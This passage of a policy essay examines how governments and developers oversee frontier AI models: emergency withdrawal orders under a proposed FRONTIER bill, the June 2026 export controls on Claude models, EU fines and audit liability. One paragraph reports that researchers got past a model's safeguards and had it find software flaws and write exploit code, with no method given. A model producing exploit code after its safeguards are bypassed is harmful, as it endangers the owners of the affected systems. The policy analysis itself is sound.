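The results conflict less than they seem to. If the model's true success rate is 15 per cent, ten attempts will all fail with a probability of

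0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

so CAISI's result is only weak evidence against the IVO's. The obvious next step is for each to run 40 attempts using the other's set-up.

Even if they do this and agree on 15 per cent, they may still disagree about what it means. CAISI might argue that withdrawing Larch's model would achieve little because other models can already plan the same attack, while the IVO might reply that Larch's is far easier to use. More testing cannot settle this, because they disagree about how much extra danger is tolerable. The bill's definitions partly support the IVO, because they exclude information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the source is not an AI model of this kind. Larch's lawyers could answer that the bill covers help with weapons only when the help is "not publicly available", and that a free model makes it publicly available.

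The Secretary has to decide, and before issuing a final order must apply any methods the department has published for judging such risks. But CAISI belongs to the same department, so the Secretary would be choosing between a private firm and their own staff. A written opinion from an outside panel within a few days would make the decision more credible while leaving it to the Secretary.

If the Secretary sides with the IVO, the case could proceed as follows:

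| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO concludes that the risk is imminent |
| 2 | It refers the case, a day before the deadline |
| 3–8 | CAISI repeats the test, and Larch gets notice and proposes a new filter |
| 9 | The Secretary serves a provisional order limiting the model to Larch's staff and government testers |
| 17 | Larch requests a hearing; the deadline is day 19 |
| 43 | The Secretary upholds the order; the deadline is day 47 |
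| 49 | The Secretary issues a final order, since the provisional one would lapse on day 50 |
| 139 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Unless it has a constitutional claim, Larch cannot go to court until day 49, 40 days after the provisional order. If the model earned $20 million a day, that delay could cost Larch $800 million. The order normally stays in force during the lawsuit, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. This is harsh on a developer that turns out to be right. But a judge is poorly placed to weigh two conflicting cyber tests in an emergency. Larch can also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Allowing a court challenge after two weeks would be a fair compromise.

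Breaking an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Obeying would cost Larch twice that much, so the more effective threats are a court injunction and up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

If the Secretary sides with CAISI and does nothing, the bill doesn't require written reasons. State attorneys general who have opted in could learn of the referral, but the public might hear nothing until the IVO's next regular report, which could come up to six months later and might be redacted. Congress should require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a week and to send Congress a copy.

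Most bad findings will not involve imminent danger, and for these the bill is much weaker. The IVO recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is adequate, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment. But the bill does not expressly oblige the developer to make the corrections, so a developer could decline and still meet every deadline. The Under Secretary could order another assessment or tighten the minimum requirements for all developers' frameworks, but has no clear power to order a particular developer to fix a particular safeguard. This is a serious gap, because a weak safeguard can be dangerous for years without the danger ever becoming imminent.

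### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already forced a frontier model off the market without an audit or any procedure of this kind. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

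Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it found that less capable models, including a competitor's, could do the same things. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

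If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government took a model off the market for something other available models could do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials published no technical finding to compare with its account. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

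Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the action was really about the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of Claude. That is possible, but the feud alone doesn't explain the administration's behaviour, because OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company objected to this becoming the long-term default.

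The best argument for the government's action is that it took only three days. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, a careful audit would have been too slow. But another company supplied the finding, and officials judged it in private. They then chose a remedy designed to keep technology from foreigners, and it cut off every American user as well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the supposedly voluntary regime had become a licensing system in practice. Just Security argues that the June executive order could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without statutory authority. Export controls already had that authority, though Congress had not designed them for judging safeguards.

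The FRONTIER bill would have only partly improved this process. Anthropic would have received the preliminary reasons, a chance to object and the conditions for lifting the order. But the controls lasted 18 days, well within the limit for a provisional order, so Anthropic normally could not have gone to court, and the government would not have had to publish anything.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to get around this limit by giving another reason for export controls, such as keeping technology from a rival country. Anthropic wants rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

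### Recalls, fines and company boards

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission act without an emergency. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises it makes in them binding.

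Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The fines under Illinois's SB 315 are far smaller. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the law does not clearly cap the total for a single day, so fines for several violations could add up.

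| Regime | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Power to stop a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER bill | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Yes, temporarily | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer | No equivalent order | $1 million, then $3 million |
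| AISI | The developer, after AISI's advice | No | None |
| White House accord | The developer, supervised by a board committee | Only the company's own | None |

AISI can warn the developer, inform ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot block a release. Its findings have still led developers to fix problems, so persuasion can work. It works best when the repair is cheap, and AISI has no good way to get a problem fixed when the developer finds the repair too expensive.

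The White House accord relies on a committee of the company's board. A board can act faster than any government because it can cancel a release the same day without a hearing. But directors answer mainly to shareholders, who may lose a great deal from a delay, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no shares. The accord would be stronger if the auditor had to send its most serious findings to the board and a public body at the same time.

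### Whether a good audit should protect a developer in court

If a model causes harm after passing an audit, the developer may want to use the audit as a defence. Protection from lawsuits would encourage developers to volunteer for audits, including those that no law covers. It would also give them some certainty, because a jury that has just heard about a disaster may find it hard to judge fairly what seemed reasonable a year earlier.

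The main objection is that protection can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It reduces the expected damage by

0.005 × $5 billion = $25 million

A developer that expects to pay for all the damage its model causes will buy a safeguard that costs less than the $25 million in damage it is expected to prevent. If passing an audit halves the developer's liability, the same safeguard saves it only $12.5 million. If the safeguard costs more than that, the developer will buy it only if the auditor insists. Reducing liability for developers that pass an audit is therefore harmless only if the auditor demands everything a careful developer would have done anyway, which is unlikely while developers know far more about their models than auditors do. Victims would also bear more of the cost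 of any damage, although they had no say in choosing the auditor.

As with audit firms, the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a developer from risking damage far beyond what it could pay. In such cases, protection from lawsuits would therefore remove little deterrence and give the developer little extra motive to be audited. The protection matters most for accidents whose damage the developer can afford to pay for, which are the cases courts handle best.

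In the United States, a medical device manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends partly on which kind of review the FDA gave the device. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance generally did not stop injured patients from suing the manufacturer under state law. In 2008 it held that the FDA's full approval process, which the riskiest devices go through, did block many such claims. According to figures the court cited, full approval took the agency about 1,200 hours per device, compared with 20 for a 510(k) review. If legislators want audits to protect AI developers from lawsuits at all, the protection should similarly depend on how thorough the audit was, with very little given for three weeks of black-box testing.

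Proposals for strong legal protection have had little success. California legislators dropped the presumption in favour of certified developers from SB 813, and the FRONTIER bill's immunity for IVOs does not extend to developers. Texas passed a narrower defence in 2025. If the state sues a company under its AI law, the company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through its own testing. This seems a better incentive than a reward for passing an audit, because the company benefits from finding a problem.

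An audit can also weaken a developer's legal position. If an auditor recommends a stronger filter and the developer refuses, the report will be valuable evidence for anyone the model later harms. That is mostly good, but it gives developers a reason to prefer vague reports. A law could reduce this incentive by barring plaintiffs from using a recommendation against a developer that carried it out on time. The protection should not cover a developer that ignored the recommendation or misled the auditor.
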